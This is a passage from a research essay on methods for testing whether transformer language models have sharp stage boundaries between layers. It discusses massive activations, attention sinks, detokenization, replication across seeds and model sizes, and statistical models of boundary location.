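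| One abrupt quantity | All 16 layers count, but layer 3 adds a huge constant to one token and layer 15 removes it | No change of processing |
| Untrained | Random weights | Not sharp |

Tracr would compress the counting program into fewer layers because the checks don't depend on each other. The researcher would therefore have to assign each check to a layer by hand and then train a model to match, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues did with their hand-written circuit. The boundary should also fall at different depths in different models, because otherwise a test that always placed the boundary in the middle would look accurate.

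The researcher would choose the test's thresholds using half of the models, then run the whole analysis on the other half without knowing which group each model came from. They would then report the share of each group that the test classifies as sharp, with separate figures for each planted width among the wide transitions. If the test classifies most four-layer transitions as sharp, it can't support a claim that a transition takes one layer.

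Small samples leave the false-alarm rate uncertain. With no false alarms in n independent models, the 95% upper limit on the rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 14% for 20 models and 4.9% for 60. Suppose the test detects 90% of the planted boundaries. With 20 gradual models and no false alarms, we could be confident only that a sharp verdict is about 6.5 times as likely with a boundary as without one. With 60, the ratio would be at least 18. These need to be 60 different programs, since 60 copies of one program trained from different seeds might all fool the test in the same way.

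The measured rates may not apply to a large language model, whose residual stream contains the results of thousands of tasks at once. Positive controls in language models themselves would therefore help.

### Massive activations as a positive control

Massive activations are among the best-traced abrupt events in language models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* named them in 2024 and defines them as activations with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. At most four appear at once, always in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear after layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32.

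Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the huge values to individual sublayers. One or two early MLPs add them, and a few late sublayers cancel them.

| Model | Layers | MLPs that add the values | Layers that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | Layer 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | Layer 4 | 39–40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | Layers 4 and 5 | 27–28 |
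| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | Layer 5 | 45–48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | Layer 7 | 35–36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | Layer 7 | 40 |

For an affected token in Llama 2 7B, the MLP's output in dimension k is approximately

output(k) ≈ λ(k) × (s · x)²

where x is the MLP's input after rescaling, s is a trigger direction that all the affected dimensions share, and λ(k) is the gain. Doubling the input's alignment with s quadruples the output, so squaring alone could turn a gradual drift towards s into an apparent jump. But the exceptionally strong weights behind this gain occur only in the MLPs that create or cancel the massive activations. The event is therefore abrupt in the weights as well as in the activations.

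*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* gives a similar account of Qwen3-4B, where the rescaling before the layer 7 MLP boosts the first token and the MLP then amplifies it. But some models take more than one step, as Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report for Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*.

The 2024 paper also tested whether models need their massive activations. Setting them to zero at the layer where they first appear in Llama 2 7B made the model's next-token predictions useless and cut its average accuracy on five question-answering tasks from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their average values instead changed accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so although the model needs them, they carry almost no information about the text.

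Given the length of the first token's vector at every layer of Llama 2 7B, a boundary test should locate the large rise at layer 2 on individual prompts and estimate its width as no more than one layer. Because the rise is so large, a test could find it and still miss smaller changes. Adding noise to the lengths until the test fails would show how large a change must be for the test to detect it.

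Sun and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter models from scratch without standard MLPs. One used single linear maps in their place, and the other used extra attention layers. In both, massive activations built up over several layers and reached only 688 and 637, compared with 3,818 in the standard model. A good test would classify the standard model's rise as sharp and the other two as gradual.

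### One abrupt quantity or two kinds of processing?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that massive activations mark the boundaries between three stages. Early layers mix information between tokens. Middle layers (20–85% of depth) mix much less and compress the representations, so that a few directions account for most of their size. Late layers refine the prediction. In six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, they found that when massive activations appear, the representations become compressed and many heads start sending most of their attention to the first token (an attention sink).

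The compression follows mathematically from the size of one token. Let c be the squared length of the first token's vector divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and let α, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others align with it. The paper proves that the largest direction's share of the total squared length is at least

(c + α) / (c + 1)

In a 1,000-token text where the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, c, the ratio of the first vector's squared length to the sum of the others' squared lengths, is about 10. One direction then accounts for at least about 91% of the total squared length, whatever the other 999 vectors are. So compression measured this way is not evidence that the model has begun to process those tokens differently.

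The change in attention is better evidence. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the massive activations in Llama 3 8B by removing the first layer's MLP output at the first token. Normally, 85–100% of heads put an average of at least 30% of their attention on that token. After the removal, none did at any depth. A head that attends mostly to the first token adds little to the residual stream, so the massive activations change how much information later layers move between tokens.

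Attention sinks don't require massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained three models with different normalisation, which kept their largest activations between 92 and 520. These models had about as many attention sinks as the standard model, or more, and predicted text slightly better. Plotting the sinks by layer in these models would show whether the sinks still begin abruptly. If they do, they would be a better candidate for a boundary than massive activations.

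The three-stage account also depends on using massive activations to define the stages. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues read answers to multiple-choice questions with the logit lens, accuracy in the larger models stayed mostly flat until 40–60% of depth and then rose sharply. They suggest that the middle layers need time to process the compressed signal, but they don't count the rise as a new stage because massive activations neither appear nor disappear there. The late boundary is also less distinct. It is defined partly by other tokens' vectors catching up in length with the first token's, and this growth begins at 40–60% of depth, long before the proposed boundary at 85%.

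The evidence so far supports the claim that massive activations change abruptly and affect attention, but not that the model's processing of text changes more generally. A stronger test would swap layers on either side of the abrupt change while holding the massive activations at their average values. If these swaps still did more damage than swaps between equally distant layers elsewhere, the layers on the two sides would differ in more than how they handle massive activations.

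### An abrupt first step in detokenization

A layer can also start a process abruptly without finishing it. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied detokenization, the early stage proposed by Lad and colleagues, in twelve models from eight families. They artificially split words that a model normally stores as one token, such as "poor" into "po" and "or". If the model reassembles the word, the state at the last piece should end up similar to the state for the unsplit word. They measured this similarity near the end of the network, at layer 30 in Llama 2 7B.

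They then paired splits the model reassembled well with splits it reassembled badly. Some pairs shared the last piece, as in "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", while others shared the first, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". For each pair, they patched the last piece's activations from the successful run into the failed run and measured how much this closed the gap in similarity.

In Llama 2 7B, the process begins in Layer 1, the second layer when counting from zero. When the split words differed in their first pieces, patching that layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap. When they differed in their last pieces, the same patch closed only 1%, but patching the MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the last. In a control using ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", patching the attention output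 closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

The rest of the process takes longer. The table gives results from patching the whole residual stream at the last piece, in pairs whose first pieces differ. The last three columns show the first layer at which the patch closes at least 80% of the gap.

| Model | Layers | Gap closed after Layer 1 (two pieces) | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
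|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | 82.8% | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 60.5% | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 62.2% | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | 30 | 51.0% | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | 32 | 15.7% | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 2.3% | 7 | 14 | 17 |

This curve has to rise from zero because the last piece is the same in both runs, so its shape is more informative than the rise itself. In Llama 2 7B, the average transition width, estimated by interpolation, is at least 1.6 layers, even for two-piece words. Busigin and Pinter conclude that detokenization takes up the first 6–30% of layers across the twelve models.

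Busigin and Pinter also describe Layer 1 as the start of the process in all twelve models, but the results support this much better for some models than for others. In the six models with rotary position encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, patching the residual stream after Layer 1 closed 52–83% of the gap. In the five that learn a separate vector for each position, it closed only 2–26%. They suggest that attention in the second group needs several layers to identify the previous token, but they haven't tested this.

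They also scaled the output of Llama 2 7B's Layer 1 MLP by different amounts. Similarity to the unsplit word rose smoothly from 0.78 with no output to 0.95 with the normal output, and they take the lack of a threshold as evidence that the MLP doesn't retrieve whole words in a discrete step. But the experiment scales the output after the MLP has computed it. Even if the MLP retrieved the word in an all-or-nothing step, adding half of its output could still move the representation about halfway. A better test would gradually change the attention signal the MLP receives, one word at a time.

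A changepoint method that reported a boundary at layer 1 of Llama 2 7B would have found a real event, but detokenization continues past that layer. The layer where detokenization ends also depends on the word. In GPT-2 XL, it moves from layer 7 to layer 17 as the number of pieces in the word rises from two to four. Words that the tokenizer always splits might behave differently, but these measurements leave them out because they require an unsplit version of each word for comparison.

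## Must a boundary recur across training seeds, model sizes and families?

A boundary has to recur only in the models the claim covers. If someone reports that Llama 3.1 8B changes stage at layer 17, results from a differently trained model can't refute that. A claim about transformers in general has to hold for new seeds, new sizes and new families, and each kind of replication rules out a different explanation.

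Training a model again with a new seed changes the initial weights and data order but keeps the same architecture, size and training text. If the boundary moves or disappears, its position depended on the particular training run. Comparing models of different sizes shows whether a rule about depth, such as "60% of the way through", predicts where the boundary falls. A new family usually changes the architecture, the tokenizer and the training data together. A boundary that recurs despite these changes doesn't depend on them. If it fails to recur, any of the three could be the reason, so nobody can attribute the differences that Zhang, Dong and Xu found between Llama and Qwen models to architecture alone.

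### Seeds that do not produce new models

Papers often report results "across seeds" without training a second language model. The seed may only select the prompts, generate the noise for an intervention, or set a probe's starting weights. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), for example, reports accuracy for "three training seeds", but these are seeds for training the probe, not the language model.

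Probe seeds can make a location look more certain than it is. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) trained 20 probes with different starting weights on layer 11 of the 12-layer GPT-2. The 95% interval for their average score ran only from 0.2817 to 0.2827, though the paper notes that this interval excludes variation between datasets, checkpoints and model families. Layer 11 was the peak under this procedure, but a second procedure with seven seeds put the peak at layer 8. The best layers had nearly equal scores, so even a very precise score left the peak's location uncertain by three layers, a quarter of the network.

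Checkpoints from one training run are not independent models either, because they share their initial weights and much of their training. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of shared initial weights by training probes on versions of BERT and comparing the directions the probes used, where 0° means identical and 90° means unrelated. Models trained on the same data from different seeds differed by more than 80°, while models with the same initial weights but slightly different data differed by only about 60°. Comparisons between seeds should therefore use the depth at which something happens, since the directions that represent it will rarely match.

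### Model sets with several training seeds

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) released 25 separately trained versions of the 12-layer BERT-Base, with 28 extra checkpoints for each of five runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the Pythia models to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with between 6 and 24 layers. Other researchers have trained ten versions of Llama 2 7B but have not released them. Someone who finds a boundary in a model with billions of parameters will therefore rarely be able to test it on a second seed.

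If a boundary appears in all of ten independent runs, the 95% lower confidence limit on the share of runs that have it is 74%. If it appears in all of 25 runs, the limit is 89%.

Researchers need a rule for excluding failed training runs. Two of the ten largest PolyPythias had sudden jumps in their training loss and unusual accuracy. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), three of eight seeds failed to converge, and the paper excluded them for poor next-token prediction before computing any measure of interpretability. Choosing which runs to exclude after seeing their boundaries could make a boundary seem to recur when it doesn't.

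Few of the published results on these models are useful for locating a boundary. Both van der Wal and Müller-Eberstein and their colleagues trained probes on a weighted sum of all the layers,

h = sum of α(l) · h(l)

where training also sets the weights α(l). A score from such a probe can't show where in the network a property becomes readable. Comparing the weights between seeds would give a rough location, but no transition width.

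*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) reports results by layer for attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in every size, but their location varied. In the smallest, six-layer model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. An average over seeds would fall between the two and hide this split, just as an average over prompts can hide individual steps.

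Trott's results on location also changed when he used a different measure of previous-token attention, but his results on timing did not. He measured only which tokens the heads attend to, not what the heads contribute to predictions, and he studied individual heads rather than whole processing stages. Still, if such a simple component can move by a sixth of the network's depth between seeds, we should not expect a boundary to recur at exactly the same layer.

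### The same boundary at a different depth

Models of different sizes usually have different numbers of layers, so deciding whether they share a boundary requires a rule for matching depths. For a 16-layer model with a boundary at about layer 10, the table shows where the corresponding boundary would fall in deeper models under three such rules.

| Layers in the model | Fixed layer (10) | Fixed fraction (60%) | Fixed distance from the output (6 layers) |
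|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 32 | 10 | 19.2 | 26 |
| 48 | 10 | 28.8 | 42 |
| 80 | 10 | 48 | 74 |

All three rules are cases of one straight line,

boundary = a + b × (number of layers)

If the boundary layer is modeled as a + b × the number of layers, a boundary at a fixed layer means b = 0, one at a fixed fraction of depth means a = 0, and one at a fixed distance from the output means b = 1. Fitting this line shows which of these rules fit the data, but only if the models differ enough in depth. If each boundary estimate has an error of two layers, models with 28, 32 and 36 layers give b a standard error of 0.35, too large to separate 0.6 from 1. With 16, 48 and 80 layers, the standard error is 0.04.

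A boundary that stays near half the network's depth across models is weaker evidence than it seems. As the straight-line example showed, fitting a step to a steady rise puts the boundary in the middle of the network, whatever the seed, size or family.

### What the second half of the network does

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, provide some of the best causal evidence for a division that recurs across sizes. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. They skipped one layer s and measured how much the update of each later layer l changed:

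change(s, l) = ‖u(l) − u′(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖

Here u(l) is the layer's normal update and u′(l) is its update after the skip. The recorded value is the largest change over all tokens and prompts, because a layer might matter only occasionally.

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers' updates much more than skipping one in the second half. But the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the model's output. To find out what the late layers contribute, they skipped a layer only for tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Layers in the second half barely affected these later tokens, apart from a few layers near the top. They conclude that the first half computes results that later tokens can reuse, while the second half refines the prediction for the current token.

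Several other measurements changed at about the same depth. Updates became smaller relative to the residual stream. Their cosine with the stream went from mostly negative to positive, which suggests that layers switched from erasing information to strengthening it. Logit-lens predictions also began to approach the final output. Csordás and colleagues call this a sharp phase transition.

The result for future tokens is the most informative because it concerns what a layer's computation is used for. Skipping the last layer can't affect later tokens, so the design fixes one end of the curve, as in patching experiments. But the design doesn't require the effect to be so small when almost 40 layers remain.

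Some of the drop may also come from the growth of the residual stream. If an update is 5% as long as the stream, removing it rotates the next layer's input by at most about 3 degrees, whatever the update does. Rescaling the skipped updates to the same relative length would show how much of the difference remains. Taking the largest change strengthens the conclusion that late layers have little influence on one another, but it doesn't show how wide the transition is on individual prompts. Csordás and colleagues don't report the transition's width or an interval for its location.

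They found a similar division near the middle of both Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126. If the boundary were always a fixed number of layers from the end, a boundary 16 layers from the end of the 8B model would fall at layer 110 of the 405B model. That is so far from the middle that even an approximate location read off a plot is evidence against the fixed-distance rule.

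The pattern was weaker in the Qwen 3 8B and 14B models, and the 64-layer 32B model behaved differently. Its layers seemed not to build on each other's results from previous tokens until around layer 40, and one layer appeared to gather most of the information from earlier positions. That layer may be a better candidate for a sharp boundary than the middle of the Llama models, but only one model had such a layer.

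### New computation or the same work over more layers

If a deeper model only spreads the same computation over more layers, each of its layers should resemble the layer at the same relative depth in a shallower model. Csordás and colleagues tested this with two Qwen 2.5 models with 28 and 48 layers. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. The predictions were best between layers at similar relative depths, and the researchers concluded that the larger model mostly performs the same computation in smaller steps.

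However, they tested only one pair of models, and the error is an average over the whole vector, so a new computation that occupies only a few directions might barely change it. If the computation accounted for 1% of the vector's squared length, it would raise a prediction error of 0.40 to only 0.41. The extra layers seem useful, since deeper models performed better across 132 open models even after Csordás and colleagues controlled for width. This doesn't show whether the extra layers do a new kind of work or the same work more precisely.

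In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared 24 models from five developers. For each text, they found the ten other texts with the most similar activations at a given layer, then counted how many of these neighbours two layers shared. The layers that matched best were at roughly the same relative depth, but the correspondence was uneven. The first 15 to 20 layers generally matched one to one, while many middle layers of the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B corresponded to only a few in the 32-layer Mistral 7B. An early boundary might therefore stay at a fixed layer as models get deeper, while a later one moves.

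Their statistical test can't choose between the three rules. It compares pairs of layers inside a diagonal band with those outside it. For models with n and m layers, where n is larger, the band contains every pair with

j ≤ i ≤ j + n − m

where i is the layer in the deeper model and j the layer in the shallower one. One edge of the band is the fixed-layer rule, the other is the fixed-distance rule, and the fixed fraction lies between them. Every pair of models passed (p < 0.005), which is good evidence that the order of representations is shared. But a gradual process would produce the same diagonal.

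In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) located two layers in each of twelve Qwen 2.5 models. The first is where updates start to strengthen the residual stream, and the second is where the logit lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3. The table averages their results over three versions of each size and three datasets.

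| Size | Layers | Updates start to strengthen the stream | Layers left | Logit lens passes the overlap threshold | Layers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 18.0 (64%) | 10.0 | 24.1 (86%) | 3.9 |
| 7B | 28 | 17.2 (62%) | 10.8 | 25.9 (92%) | 2.1 |
| 14B | 48 | 30.1 (63%) | 17.9 | 45.7 (95%) | 2.3 |
| 32B | 64 | 45.1 (70%) | 18.9 | 60.8 (95%) | 3.2 |

Hu and colleagues interpret both changes as a move from computation to refinement. But the change in the updates stays closer to a fixed fraction of depth, while the change in the logit lens stays two to four layers from the end. The gap grows from 6–9 layers in the 28-layer models to about 16 in the deeper ones. The overlap threshold marks a late point on its curve, which explains why there is a gap but not why the two changes scale differently with depth. If the curve stretched uniformly, every point on it would keep its relative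 depth, and the three layers left in the 28-layer models would become about seven in the 64-layer one instead of staying at three.

This comparison covers only three depths, and the versions of each size are not independent, since some are fine-tuned from others. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their logit-lens measures are unstable. In one model, a related measure placed the change at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layers 20 and 24 on the other two datasets.

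Comparing models of different depths also tests whether a boundary is sharp. If a gradual transition stretches in proportion to depth, one that takes 4 layers in a 28-layer model should take about 9 in a 64-layer model. A sharp boundary should take about one layer in both.

### When a boundary fails to recur

The argument for treating a failed replication as a refutation is that researchers study individual models mainly to learn about a wider class. Sellam and colleagues distinguish the artifact (one trained model) from the procedure that produced it. A boundary found in one seed and absent from nine others describes the procedure poorly, however carefully someone measured it.

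But a boundary found in only one model may still be real in that model. Massive activations start at different layers in different models, and the evidence in each model comes from that model's own weights. Trott also points out that mechanisms can correspond in ways other than position, such as performing the same function, emerging at the same point in training or having the same relation to other components. For instance, a boundary could always follow the layer that gathers information from earlier tokens, even though that layer's number changes.

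The onset layers that Pola and Balasubramanian found in three Llama sizes suggest that a boundary can also be specific to a task. The kind of training may matter too. Csordás and colleagues found that harder problems did not make pretrained models rely on later layers, but small models trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more depth for later steps. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports a similar effect of training in GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on a reasoning task. Models trained with fewer constraints reached plausible answers earlier on easier problems, while those trained to preserve their general language ability did not.

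A researcher can make any failed claim fit the results by narrowing it. If they test ten seeds, find a boundary only in the fourth, and limit the claim to that model, they have selected the model after seeing the results. The narrower claim needs new evidence, such as an intervention on fresh prompts in the same model, and it gives no reason to expect a boundary in other models.

Replication doesn't prove that a boundary is real, because an artefact can recur just as reliably. The CKA blocks that Nguyen and colleagues traced to plain backgrounds, for example, recurred across training seeds. The choice of measure can also affect comparisons between families. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026), one similarity measure showed the gap between types of text narrowing over the earliest layers and then widening, while two others showed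 it growing until mid-network and then levelling off. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) extends the comparison to 26 protein models from seven families and finds that a subset of layers often performs most of the useful computation, while the others mainly refine the result. Human language alone is therefore unlikely to explain such uneven use of depth, but the finding doesn't show a sharp boundary between the two groups of layers.

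### Separating the sources of variation

A hierarchical model can estimate how much of the variation in a boundary's location comes from prompts, seeds and sizes. For prompt i in a model with seed j and size s,

t(i, j, s) = a + b × L(s) + size(s) + seed(j, s) + prompt(i, j, s)

Here t is the boundary's depth in layers and L(s) is the number of layers. The first two terms are the depth rule, and the other three are deviations from it, each with mean zero and its own standard deviation. The prompt term also includes fitting error, which a researcher should estimate and remove.

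| Standard deviation | What a small value supports |
|---|---|
| Between prompts | The boundary stays at one layer within a trained model |
| Between seeds | Retraining the same model would put the boundary at about the same layer |
| Between sizes | The depth rule predicts the boundary in models of other sizes |

Suppose that the standard deviation is 3 layers between prompts and 1.5 between seeds. With 1,000 prompts in one model, the standard error of that model's average boundary is 0.095 layers. As an estimate of the average over all possible seeds, the same number has a standard error of 1.5 layers, and more prompts won't reduce it. Ten seeds with only 100 prompts each would bring it down to

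√(1.5²/10 + 3²/1,000) = 0.48 layers

This calculation assumes that each seed gets different prompts. If all seeds get the same prompts, the statistical model needs another term for prompts that have early or late boundaries in every seed. Sellam and colleagues handle this with the Multi-Bootstrap, which resamples the seeds and the test items separately, then recalculates the average for each combined sample. Researchers should also plot the individual seeds, because a normal distribution would poorly describe a split like the one between layers 3 and 4.

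Comparing families would require another level, and two or three families are too few to estimate the variation between them. Comparing sizes raises a similar problem, because PolyPythias has five sizes but only three depths. Its three smallest models all have six layers.

None of these standard deviations measures transition width, which needs its own hierarchical model. That model should preferably be fitted to the logarithm of the width, because widths can't be negative and may differ severalfold between prompts. To support a claim about the training procedure, the estimated typical width should stay near one layer even for untested seeds.
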